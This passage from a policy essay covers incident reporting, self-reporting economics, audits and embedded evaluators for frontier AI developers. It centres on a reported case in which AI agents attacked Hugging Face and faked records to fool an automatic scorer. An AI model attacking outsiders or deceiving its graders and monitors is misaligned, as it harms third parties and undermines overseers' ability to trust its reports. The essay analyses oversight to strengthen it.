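The investigators also shared a possible point of failure with the system under investigation. They couldn't read so many long transcripts, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The model made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. METR saw no specific sign that the model lied, but wasn't confident that it would have detected a lie.

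The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full inquiry should trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies address the causes. METR expects that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner. Even the narrow inquiry into the Hugging Face attack began after the victim, law enforcement and the public knew about it. Such an investigation can explain an incident and correct the company's account of it, but something else has to reveal the incident first.

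### Whether the law required a report

California's SB 53 has required developers to report "critical safety incidents" since January. The law's definition of the term has four branches, much like the Illinois definition described earlier. The EU Code of Practice has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which includes cyberattacks. The two sets of rules give different results when applied to the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three breaches.

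| Test | Attack on Hugging Face | Anthropic's breaches |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: access to or theft of model weights that causes death or injury | No | No |
| SB 53: harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass | No; the known damage is far below the threshold | No known harm on that scale |
| SB 53: loss of control that causes death or injury | Control lost, but no known injury | No known injury |
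| SB 53: a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable | Probably not; the internet connection was a human mistake |
| EU Code: serious cybersecurity breach | Probably | Possibly, depending on how serious the breaches were |

The known harm to Hugging Face's customers was small. Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently related to cybersecurity challenges and their solutions. The second branch of SB 53 covers only harm on the statute's catastrophic scale, so even a much worse attack could fall outside that branch.

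The remaining possible ground for reporting is deception. The case for reporting is that the agents faked records, and that OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception. OpenAI has also called the incident a "warning shot". The case against is that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. A lawyer could argue that a scorer isn't one of the developer's "controls or monitoring". The developer is also the first to judge whether the faked records showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

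The main doubt about applying the EU Code is whether it covers the research model that drove the attack, because the EU's rules apply to models that a company places on the market, and this one was for internal use only. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, was also involved, so it would be difficult to argue that the Code didn't apply at all.

On 20 July, OpenAI discovered its involvement in the attack. If the attack was reportable, a report would have been due by 25 July in Europe and by 4 August in California. OpenAI's public announcement came before both dates. If the alert of 27 June had counted as the discovery, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, in the middle of the attack.

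Because these deadlines start when a breach is discovered, companies have no incentive under them to look for breaches. Anthropic's earliest breach happened in April, but the company could have met a 15-day deadline by reporting it in early August. A developer could avoid missing the deadline by never searching its records. If legislators want to hear about such breaches while the information is still useful, they need to require developers to search for them as well as report them.

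The public doesn't know whether OpenAI or Anthropic filed a report with California or the EU's AI Office. California keeps such reports confidential, and its yearly summary may not show whether either company filed one. Other states have turned to their investigative powers. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and that attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve its internal documents.

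## Why honest self-reporting depends on a chance of being checked

A developer that discovers a reportable incident can decide to keep quiet. Arun Malik published an economic model of self-reporting by polluting firms in 1993. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, independently added self-reporting to the general theory of law enforcement. In their model, an offender reports a violation only if the penalty for reporting is no greater than the penalty for concealment multiplied by the chance of detection.

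### A model of the decision

Suppose a report costs a company c, which includes repairs, lost customers and attention from regulators. If the company conceals the incident, it pays nothing unless somebody discovers it, which happens with probability p. The company then pays c anyway, plus a fine F for the concealment. The expected cost of concealment is p(c + F), so a company that cares only about money reports if

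p ≥ c/(c + F).

If c is $10 million and F is $1 million, the company reports only if the chance of discovery is at least 91%. If F is $100 million, a 9% chance is enough.

These figures are illustrative, but $1 million is the real maximum civil penalty per violation in California for a large developer that fails to report an incident, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model with a computing cost of $1 billion, the maximum would have been $100 million.

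The table gives the chance of discovery needed to make reporting worthwhile.

| Cost of reporting | Fine of $1 million | Fine of $10 million | Fine of $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| $1 million | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| $10 million | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| $100 million | 99% | 91% | 50% |

A $1 million fine gives a developer good reason to report a cheap incident but little reason to report an expensive one, even though the state probably most needs to hear about the expensive ones.

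The table may be too pessimistic. Customers and prosecutors often punish a cover-up more than the original mistake, which adds to F. California also keeps incident reports confidential, so a report may harm a developer much less than public exposure would. But p is the chance that somebody discovers the incident and can prove that the developer knew about it. If investigators could prove this for only half of the concealed incidents they discovered, p would be half the chance of discovery.

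Smaller developers have even less reason to report. California's reporting duty applies to every frontier developer, but the penalty that Morrison Foerster describes applies only to large ones. Unless another law penalises a smaller company for failing to report, its F is zero, and the formula then requires a 100% chance of discovery.

### How an audit can produce reports

Audits, whistleblowers and outside detection all raise the chance that a concealed incident is exposed. Suppose reporting an incident costs $10 million and the fine for concealment is $100 million. Whistleblowers and outsiders together have a 6% chance of exposing a concealed incident, and an audit independently has a 10% chance. The combined chance is 15.4%, above the 9% needed, so the developer reports every incident it knows about.

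Now suppose the state abolishes the audit because it seems to duplicate the reports. The chance of exposure falls to 6%, the developer stops reporting, and the state hears about only 6% of the incidents. The audit would have caught just one concealed incident in ten, but the reports depended on it. The audit and the reporting duty are complements here, even though they reveal the same incidents.

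While the audit was in force, the auditors would have found nothing that the developer hadn't already reported. This complicates the test suggested earlier for Illinois, of counting how many of the auditors' findings had already reached the state as incident reports. If nearly all of them had, the audit might be redundant, or it might be the reason the developer reported them. A better test would be whether reporting changes when audits begin or become more frequent, although with so few developers it would be hard to rule out other causes.

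Real developers wouldn't all go from reporting everything to reporting nothing, because some incidents cost more to report than others. Rearranging the formula gives the highest cost at which a developer would still report an incident, pF/(1 − p). In this example, abolishing the audit lowers that limit from about $18 million to about $6 million.

Reports can still replace some of the checking. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies have broken a rule and inspectors examine a random 20% of companies, or 200. If the 100 offenders report themselves, the inspectors need to examine only 20% of the other 900, or 180. Kaplow and Shavell prove that self-reporting lets the state achieve the same deterrence as inspection alone at a lower cost, provided that processing the reports doesn't cost too much. But they also find that the best inspection rate is never zero, because without inspections offenders would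 have no reason to pay even a reduced penalty.

In their model, when some offences do more harm than others, companies that report nothing should face the highest chance of inspection. Companies that admit the worst offences don't need to be inspected, since they have already accepted the highest penalty. If a regulator instead sent auditors to whichever developer files the most incident reports, it would discourage reporting and leave developers that report nothing uninspected.

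Self-reporting saves the most when the authorities know that something happened but not who did it, because a confession ends the search. Hugging Face was in a similar position in July 2026, when it knew that an AI system had attacked it but not whose system it was. Kaplow and Shavell recommend a larger discount for an offender who confesses early, while there is still little evidence. With a full penalty of $110 million and a 10% chance of detection, an offender will confess if the penalty for confessing is no more than $11 million. Once the chance has risen to 80%, a penalty of $88 million is low enough.

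California's legislators weakened several parts of this system at once. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill as amended that September, lists amendments that dropped the independent audits planned from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. For an incident that costs $10 million to report, the lower penalty raises the chance of discovery needed to make honest reporting worthwhile from 50% to 91%, and the other two changes make discovery less likely. The amendments also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Incidents that cause harm are harder to hide, so the chance of discovery may be higher for those that remain reportable.

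### Who checks the auditor

An audit raises p only if the auditor tells the truth. The auditor may lose a client by reporting honestly, and it faces no consequences for a false report unless somebody checks.

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to commission yearly environmental audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The state's safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for a false report. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the required measurements.

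Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They ran a two-year trial with 473 plants and randomly chose about half of them for four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, set at 45,000 rupees in the first year.
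- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the repeat readings.

At the plants that kept the old system, only 7% of the auditors' readings for particulates (a harmful form of air pollution) were above the legal limit, while 59% of the colleges' readings were. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. The auditors were apparently inventing numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

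The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from better firms joining the trial.

The plants also polluted less. Their emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network that Duflo and her co-authors belong to. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this drop, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely.

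In the year before the trial, that regulator had cut off utilities at about one in ten of the plants. More truthful audits might have less effect in a state whose regulator has little power to act on the results.

Duflo and colleagues can't say which of the four changes mattered most, because they introduced them all together. They have weaker evidence that checking and pay both helped. Auditors reported higher pollution as soon as the accuracy bonus began, and auditors at comparison plants became more accurate after the colleges had rechecked one of their clients. Inspecting more often was less effective. According to a summary of the wider project on Grantome, a database of research grants, extra government inspections improved compliance only modestly and at high cost, because inspectors had to visit and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up. Gujarat began assigning auditors at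 random across the state in 2015.

The Illinois audit law bans payments that depend on the result, which addresses only part of what went wrong in Gujarat. Rechecking would also be harder for AI. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later, but it can't easily repeat an auditor's interviews or judge how carefully engineers followed a procedure months earlier. It could, though, re-examine a random sample of the logs and test results that the first auditor used.

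### When punishment suppresses reports

Many safety specialists would object that more checking and larger fines are the wrong approach. People hide mistakes when they expect punishment, and a regulator that fines every admission may soon stop receiving any. Livernois and McKenna (1996) offer some theoretical support in *Truth or Consequences*, arguing that when firms must report their own compliance and the regulator can enforce compliance, lower fines for breaking a pollution standard can lead more firms to meet it. A plausible reason is that a firm will admit a violation if the fine is low, and the regulator can then make it fix the problem.

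This is compatible with the model, because a fine for the incident has the opposite effect from a fine for concealing it. Suppose again that reporting costs $10 million and concealment carries a fine of $100 million, so the company reports if the chance of discovery is at least 9%. If the state adds a $90 million fine for the incident itself, reporting costs $100 million, and the company reports only if the chance of discovery is at least 50%. A state that wants more reports should therefore keep penalties low for incidents that companies report and fine concealment heavily.

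Under SB 53, a large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, but it can face the same fine for breaking its own safety framework, and an honest report may reveal that it did. California Legislature records show that business groups objected to the bill because a developer could be fined $1 million for a paperwork error and might not know all the facts within 15 days. If employees fear that any mistake in a report could lead to a fine, they may write as little as possible. The final law reduces this problem by letting a developer amend its report when it learns more, according to the text on Counsel Stack.

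The FAA generally doesn't penalise a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to NASA's confidential reporting system, but this protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

Immunity works best for honest mistakes, since a penalty does little to deter something that nobody chose to do. Pilots also have a strong reason to avoid mistakes, because they could die in a crash. A developer may not have such a reason. Suppose it can save $20 million by skipping a safety test, and knows that it will pay no penalty if it reports any incident that follows. Unless the incident would be expensive for other reasons, the developer has a financial reason to skip the test. Kaplow and Shavell therefore don't recommend complete immunity for deliberate offences. They would set the penalty for those who confess equal to the expected penalty for those who don't, so that confessing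 is worthwhile but the offence isn't any more attractive.

One compromise is to protect the engineer who reports a mistake but not the company whose schedule made the mistake likely. Existing schemes tend to do the opposite. In their work on corporate crime, Angelucci and Han observe that leniency for companies that report often also shields the employees involved, while schemes for employees who report are rare.

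Immunity for people who report their own mistakes doesn't remove the need for checks. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude may report it because a controller could have seen it on radar, and the report gives protection if the FAA investigates. If nobody could ever find out, the pilot would need a reason other than immunity to report it.

### Whistleblowers as a source of detection

Employees are often the only people outside management who could know that a company has hidden an incident. California already protected employees who reported violations of the law. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the think tank LawAI, explains that SB 53 made it illegal for a developer to leave a critical safety incident unreported, which extended that protection to any employee who reasonably believes a developer has done so. Because the reporting duty makes whistleblowing safer, developers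 have a reason to obey it.

Suppose 20 employees know about a concealed incident and each has an independent 1% chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one does is 18%. That is enough to make the developer report a $10 million incident if the fine is $100 million. If the fine is only $1 million, the chance would have to be 91%, and each employee would need about an 11% chance of coming forward. But employees don't decide independently. If they all fear for their jobs or all consider the incident trivial, 20 witnesses may be no better than one.

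A developer could also reduce the risk by telling fewer people about the incident, which might make it harder to fix. But LawAI point out that once a company has reported an urgent incident, it has a reason to tell its staff, so that they don't go to the Attorney General believing it stayed silent.

SB 53 also protects some employees who warn of a danger when nobody has broken the law. This applies only to staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and LawAI says it is unclear how many employees that includes. The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk, for which the law sets a threshold of 50 people harmed, and an engineer worried about a new model can't easily estimate whether it might harm 40 people or 60.

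The law doesn't protect contractors or evaluation companies, although developers often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. A testing partner like the one that worked with Anthropic on its cybersecurity evaluations could therefore lose a client by reporting it.

The maximum state fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is $10,000, one hundredth of the maximum for failing to report an incident. LawAI think a lawsuit could be a stronger deterrent than the fine, because a whistleblower who wins may receive damages. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) describes relief as limited to injunctions and legal fees. The accounts may differ because LawAI also count remedies from California's general labour law.

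People outside the company can also report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, so a victim such as Hugging Face wouldn't have to wait for the developer to report one. The office has to review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to read the public's.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the developer knows about the incident and recognises that it is reportable. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a firm that doesn't know a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. A larger fine for concealment wouldn't make that firm report, or the hospital staff who didn't think most of the harm their patients suffered was reportable. If nobody had noticed the access to Australia's Medicare portal, a larger fine also wouldn't have shortened the 84 days before the government learned of it. Training, monitoring and clear definitions would help more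 in such cases, and so might an auditor who pointed out what staff had missed.

Companies also care about more than fines. Livernois and McKenna wrote their paper to explain why a surprisingly large share of firms meet pollution standards even though the expected penalties are low. Anthropic searched its old test records and disclosed three breaches that SB 53 probably didn't require it to report. Its managers may have thought disclosure was right, or that customers would value it. They may also have expected somebody to discover the breaches anyway after OpenAI's announcement, and that motive would fit the model quite well.

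A strong safety culture may lead staff to report without thinking about the chance of being checked. But a regulator can't easily tell from outside whether a developer has such a culture, and the developer's managers may change or come under more pressure from competitors.

Finally, in the model each incident is a single decision, but a developer and its regulator may deal with each other for decades. If the regulator catches a developer hiding one incident, it can inspect that developer more closely for years, so the fine may be only a small part of the penalty for concealment. The regulator's reputation also matters, because a developer that sees it punish a competitor's honest report may be less willing to report its own incidents. Long relationships can also weaken enforcement, because an official who has relied on a company's cooperation for ten years may be reluctant to believe that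 it has hidden something, or to risk the relationship by asking.

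## Whether company staff, private auditors and public bodies are interchangeable

A state that decides it needs an audit still has to decide who should carry it out. Replacing a private auditor with a company employee or a government inspector can matter as much as replacing the audit with a different mechanism, such as incident reports.

Suppose someone has to check that a developer kept its promise to test each new model for its ability to help with biological weapons. A company employee could find the test records in an hour, but normally couldn't tell the public if they were missing. A private auditor might be free to tell the public, but would have to ask the company for the records. A government inspector could demand the records if a statute allowed it, but might not understand them. All three could follow the same written instructions and might be equivalent for finding out whether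 the test took place, but they aren't equivalent for informing outsiders.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares possible auditors on their independence, resources, competence and access. It also matters here whether an auditor can compel a company to hand over evidence and whether it must report to anyone outside the company. The table describes typical arrangements, which a particular law or contract could change.

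| Performer | Access | Expertise | Independence | Power to compel | Duty to tell outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's risk staff | Broad | Know the company's own models well | Low; they answer to managers | Only what managers allow | Usually none |
| Internal audit team | Broad, if the board supports it | Strong on procedures; may lack AI specialists | Independent of managers but not of the company | Through the board | Usually none |
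| Private auditor hired by the developer | Whatever the contract grants | Can bring in specialists | Weakened by the hope of being hired again | None, though it can refuse to give a clean report | Depends on contract or statute |
| Auditor appointed by a public body | Depends on mandate and security clearance | Can be highly specialised | Higher, because the developer doesn't choose it | Through the public body | To the public body |
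| Public body | Broad, if the law grants it | Slow to build up | Independent of the developer but not of politics | Yes, if a statute provides it | To government, and to the public if the law says so |

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had different powers to obtain evidence. METR had to notice that transcripts were missing and ask OpenAI for more, whereas Alabama's attorney general could send a subpoena. But an attorney general's office might not have known which transcripts to ask for.

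### Internal audit and the three-lines model

Large companies, especially in finance, often divide responsibility for risk according to the three-lines model. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes three roles:

1. Managers and the teams that build and sell the product are responsible for its risks.
2. A risk function helps them, monitors how they handle the risks and challenges their decisions.
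3. Internal audit checks whether both groups are doing this well, and reports directly to the board of directors.

At an AI developer, the team building a model might test it for dangerous capabilities, and risk management staff might question how the team interpreted the results. An internal auditor would ask whether the tests could have found such capabilities, and whether anyone had played down an unwelcome result.

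Schuett argues that boards need internal audit because most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and the executives may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer can tell the board how large the risks are, but somebody else needs to tell it how far to trust that estimate. Schuett cites the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 as a cautionary example, since some directors reportedly dismissed him because they felt he had withheld information. He acknowledges that nobody can tell whether an internal auditor would have changed the outcome.

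Internal auditors could also check whether a developer keeps the promises in its safety framework. Some frameworks require the developer to pause if its safeguards are inadequate. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the people who judge the safeguards have a strong reason to find them adequate. An auditor who attends their meetings and reads their documents might notice that they are treating the assessment as a formality. Schuett adds that employees could take concerns to internal audit more safely than to their own managers.

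The evidence that internal audit works comes from other industries. Schuett cites studies that link it to stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention, but companies that are already well run may be more likely to have good auditors. He also warns that internal audit slows work down, can be captured by senior managers, and depends on the auditors' ability to recognise bad practice.

OpenAI's missed alert of 27 June suggests that an internal auditor might be better than an outsider at noticing when warnings aren't reaching the right people. An outside auditor who visits once a year would have needed luck to notice the problem in time. An internal auditor could regularly pick a few alerts and check whether each one reached someone with the authority to stop a test.

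*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers what internal auditors should examine. Auditing the models gives the most direct evidence of danger, but the findings go out of date quickly and the work needs scarce specialists. Auditing governance, such as who can block a release, is cheaper and the findings last longer, but a company with a sound approval process can still approve a dangerous model. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, fall between the two on cost and how long their findings last.

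A company can also hire an outside firm to do some or all of its internal audit. "Internal" then describes whom the auditors report to, not who employs them. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in having a chief auditor on the staff who brings in outside specialists. In California, though, SB 53's extra whistleblower protection covers employees who assess the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes an internal auditor on the staff, but it doesn't include contractors, even if they work on the same audit and raise the same concern.

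Even an excellent internal auditor can do little to reassure the public. The auditor reports to the board, which usually doesn't have to publish the auditor's findings, so a company whose auditor has found serious problems may look the same from outside as a company with no auditor. If the directors want to release a model too early, the auditor has nobody higher in the company to turn to.

### What developers have promised

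Few developers have publicly committed to internal audit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework didn't mention the practice and 100% if the commitment was exemplary. Two other researchers then reviewed every score for consistency. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%.

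The scores on independent oversight varied widely, as these seven companies show:

| Company | Internal audit | External audit | Executive risk officer | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| G42 | 25% | 90% | 25% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% | 25% | 10% or less |
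| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | 0% | 90% |
| xAI | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% or less |

The other five companies scored 0% on internal audit. None of the 12 scored 50% or more on both internal and external audit.

Under OpenAI's framework, a board committee can review management's decisions and demand reports from the company's leaders, and the full board can reverse decisions. These powers explain the score of 90%. But the framework includes no internal audit, so the committee may depend on the people it oversees for its information. Schuett wanted internal audit to solve this problem.

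A company can score high for external audit even if no outsider checks whether its safeguards work. Anthropic committed to a third-party review roughly once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures. All 12 companies scored 0% on a criterion about letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

These scores measure promises in one document per company, so a company could score too low because it hasn't published its good practices, or too high because it doesn't keep its promises. Anthropic has since replaced the framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that received the highest score for external audit.

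### How much an audit can establish

Two outside auditors may also differ greatly in how much they check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and actual practice; any deliberate concealment |
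| 2: moderate | At least several months | Careless safety practices; selective reporting of favourable test results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

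At level 1, the auditor tests one system, reads a limited set of internal documents and largely accepts what the company says. The auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, the auditor interviews staff, repeats a sample of the company's tests and confirms that the company followed its release procedure.

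A press release could describe either a level 1 or a level 2 audit as a successful independent audit. The two might be equivalent for detecting a dangerous capability that shows up in ordinary tests. But if a regulator wants to know whether the company hid unfavourable results, a level 1 audit can't replace a level 2 audit. The White House accord sets no technical standard for its "auditor or evaluator", so a company could apparently keep its promise with either.

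A thorough audit can also examine the wrong system. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor might approve a company's best-known product while the company runs a riskier model elsewhere. METR attributed about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack to an unreleased research model, which an audit of OpenAI's public products would not have covered.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They estimate, very roughly, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. A company just large enough to count as a large developer under the state laws would spend 0.2% of its yearly revenue on a $1 million audit, so cost alone is a weak reason to avoid one. Levels 3 and 4 weren't yet feasible when the paper appeared in January 2026.

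Who performs the audit matters more at higher levels. At level 3, someone other than the audited company must fund the audit, and at level 4 governments would probably have to take part. A private firm paid by the developer could therefore perform a level 1 audit but not a level 3 audit, however skilled its staff.

The levels combine several things that can vary separately. METR read more than a thousand internal transcripts from OpenAI but spent only six days at the company's offices and investigated one incident, so a single level wouldn't describe its work well. Several contributors to the proposal also work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and those organisations could gain work if governments adopted the proposal.

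### Choosing between public and private auditors

Stein and colleagues studied nine auditing regimes, mostly American, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. They derived three steps for deciding who should audit:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. It is more critical if the possible harm is severe, the risks are uncertain, claims are expensive to verify or the evidence is sensitive. A critical audit needs a public body or an auditor appointed by one.
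2. Ask who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could build them up efficiently. If there are a great many audits and little of the evidence is sensitive, private auditors may be more practical.
3. Choose the auditor whose strengths match those needs.

Comparing radio equipment with nuclear plants shows why the second step matters. A regulator can't test every kind of radio device on the market, and a faulty radio does relatively little harm, so private parties do most of the testing. A cyberattack on a nuclear plant could be catastrophic, and there are few enough nuclear companies for public bodies to be closely involved.

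Stein and colleagues recommend dividing audits of frontier AI between public bodies and private auditors. Public bodies should take part directly when evaluating the most serious risks requires access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors, overseen by a public body, could check governance and security and run standard tests through a model's ordinary interface. Public evaluators might be able to handle the number of audits because there are so few frontier developers, but Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU could need hundreds of staff.

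Different people can also perform different parts of one audit: designing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In the nuclear cybersecurity regime, company staff help to collect evidence but only public bodies judge it. Similarly, a developer's engineers might adequately replace government staff in extracting test records, provided that outsiders choose the records and interpret them.

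This is useful guidance for designing an audit system, but weaker evidence about what works. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies tend to be more involved in auditing more critical industries, but didn't measure whether those industries have better audits. They assumed that a regime works well when the auditor's characteristics suit the risks. Established methods alone don't make a private auditor safe to rely on. Factory auditors in Gujarat used such methods to measure ordinary pollution, yet many reported false readings when the factories chose and paid them.

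Illinois will have roughly the private half of this division, because large developers there will need a yearly independent audit but the state doesn't separately require a government body to evaluate the models. California's validation process for AI auditors could help developers find a competent auditor, but SB 53 doesn't require them to hire one.

Public bodies can also make mistakes. Tests run by the UK AI Security Institute, for example, led to unsanctioned action against outsiders. Government evaluators may be less likely to favour a developer, but they need technical supervision as much as private firms do.

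### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators rarely have both an employee's access and an outsider's freedom to publish. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company and give them access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with non-profits, which would use their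 own funding.

METR has six people at Anthropic with employee-level access, according to comments from security companies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. One commentator, Jacob Krell, calls this a real step but doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer, because they could spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

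On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each will receive internal resources based on the needs of its evaluation, which could include source code, training data and discussions with researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they aren't getting the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI says the agreements fulfill its commitments under the White House accord. Both claims could be true, because the accord requires less than Altman promised.

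Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Apollo plans to publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess.

The companies and the evaluators have disagreed about who decides what to publish. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the negotiations as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wasn't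 seeking approval over full reports and would redact only confidential information.

Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. But OpenAI can remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

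Employees also have to be willing to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the weeks before it signed the agreements. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says that all three broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the dismissed employees says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. If so, an evaluator could have full access to the building and still learn little from the people who work there.

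### Whether companies should be free to choose

A developer could reasonably argue that it should be the one to choose between its own staff and outsiders. Its staff know the systems, can start immediately and can fix a problem on the day they find it. Outsiders might take valuable information to a competitor, a concern both Anthropic and OpenAI have raised with evaluators, according to Reuters' sources. Outside testing also has limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is difficult to learn much from test results about how a model will behave in other settings. If the aim is to find and repair defects, a strong internal team might do better than three weeks of outside testing.

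Giving outsiders access puts trade secrets at risk, but developers can reduce that risk without excluding them. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict conditions, and that AI auditors could similarly work on company premises or on monitored devices. They think an auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. This would partly make up for a private auditor's inability to compel disclosure.

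If developers can choose who checks them, a careful one may invite a demanding auditor while a careless one uses its own staff, since each developer knows more about its own safety than anyone else does. The public would then get the least independent information about the companies that most need checking, and good security can't solve that problem. A rule that requires some outside review of every developer avoids it, even if company staff still do most of the checking.

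An outside auditor could check a sample of the internal auditors' work and, if it proves reliable, use it instead of reviewing everything again. Suppose internal auditors review 500 safety decisions in a year, and an outside auditor repeats the review for a random 50. If the internal auditors got 25 of the 500 wrong, the sample would have about a 93% chance of including at least one of those errors. If they got only five wrong, the chance would be about 41%.

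But the outsider also has to know that the list of 500 is complete. If the company leaves decisions about an unreleased model off the list, no sample will include them. METR dealt with a similar problem at OpenAI by randomly checking the agents' message board. An outside auditor could likewise start from records of computing use or staff calendars, choose some entries at random, and ask to see the safety decision behind each one.

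## Whether liability and insurance can replace safety rules

A legislature could drop audit and reporting requirements, let developers choose their own precautions, and make them pay for any harm they cause. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

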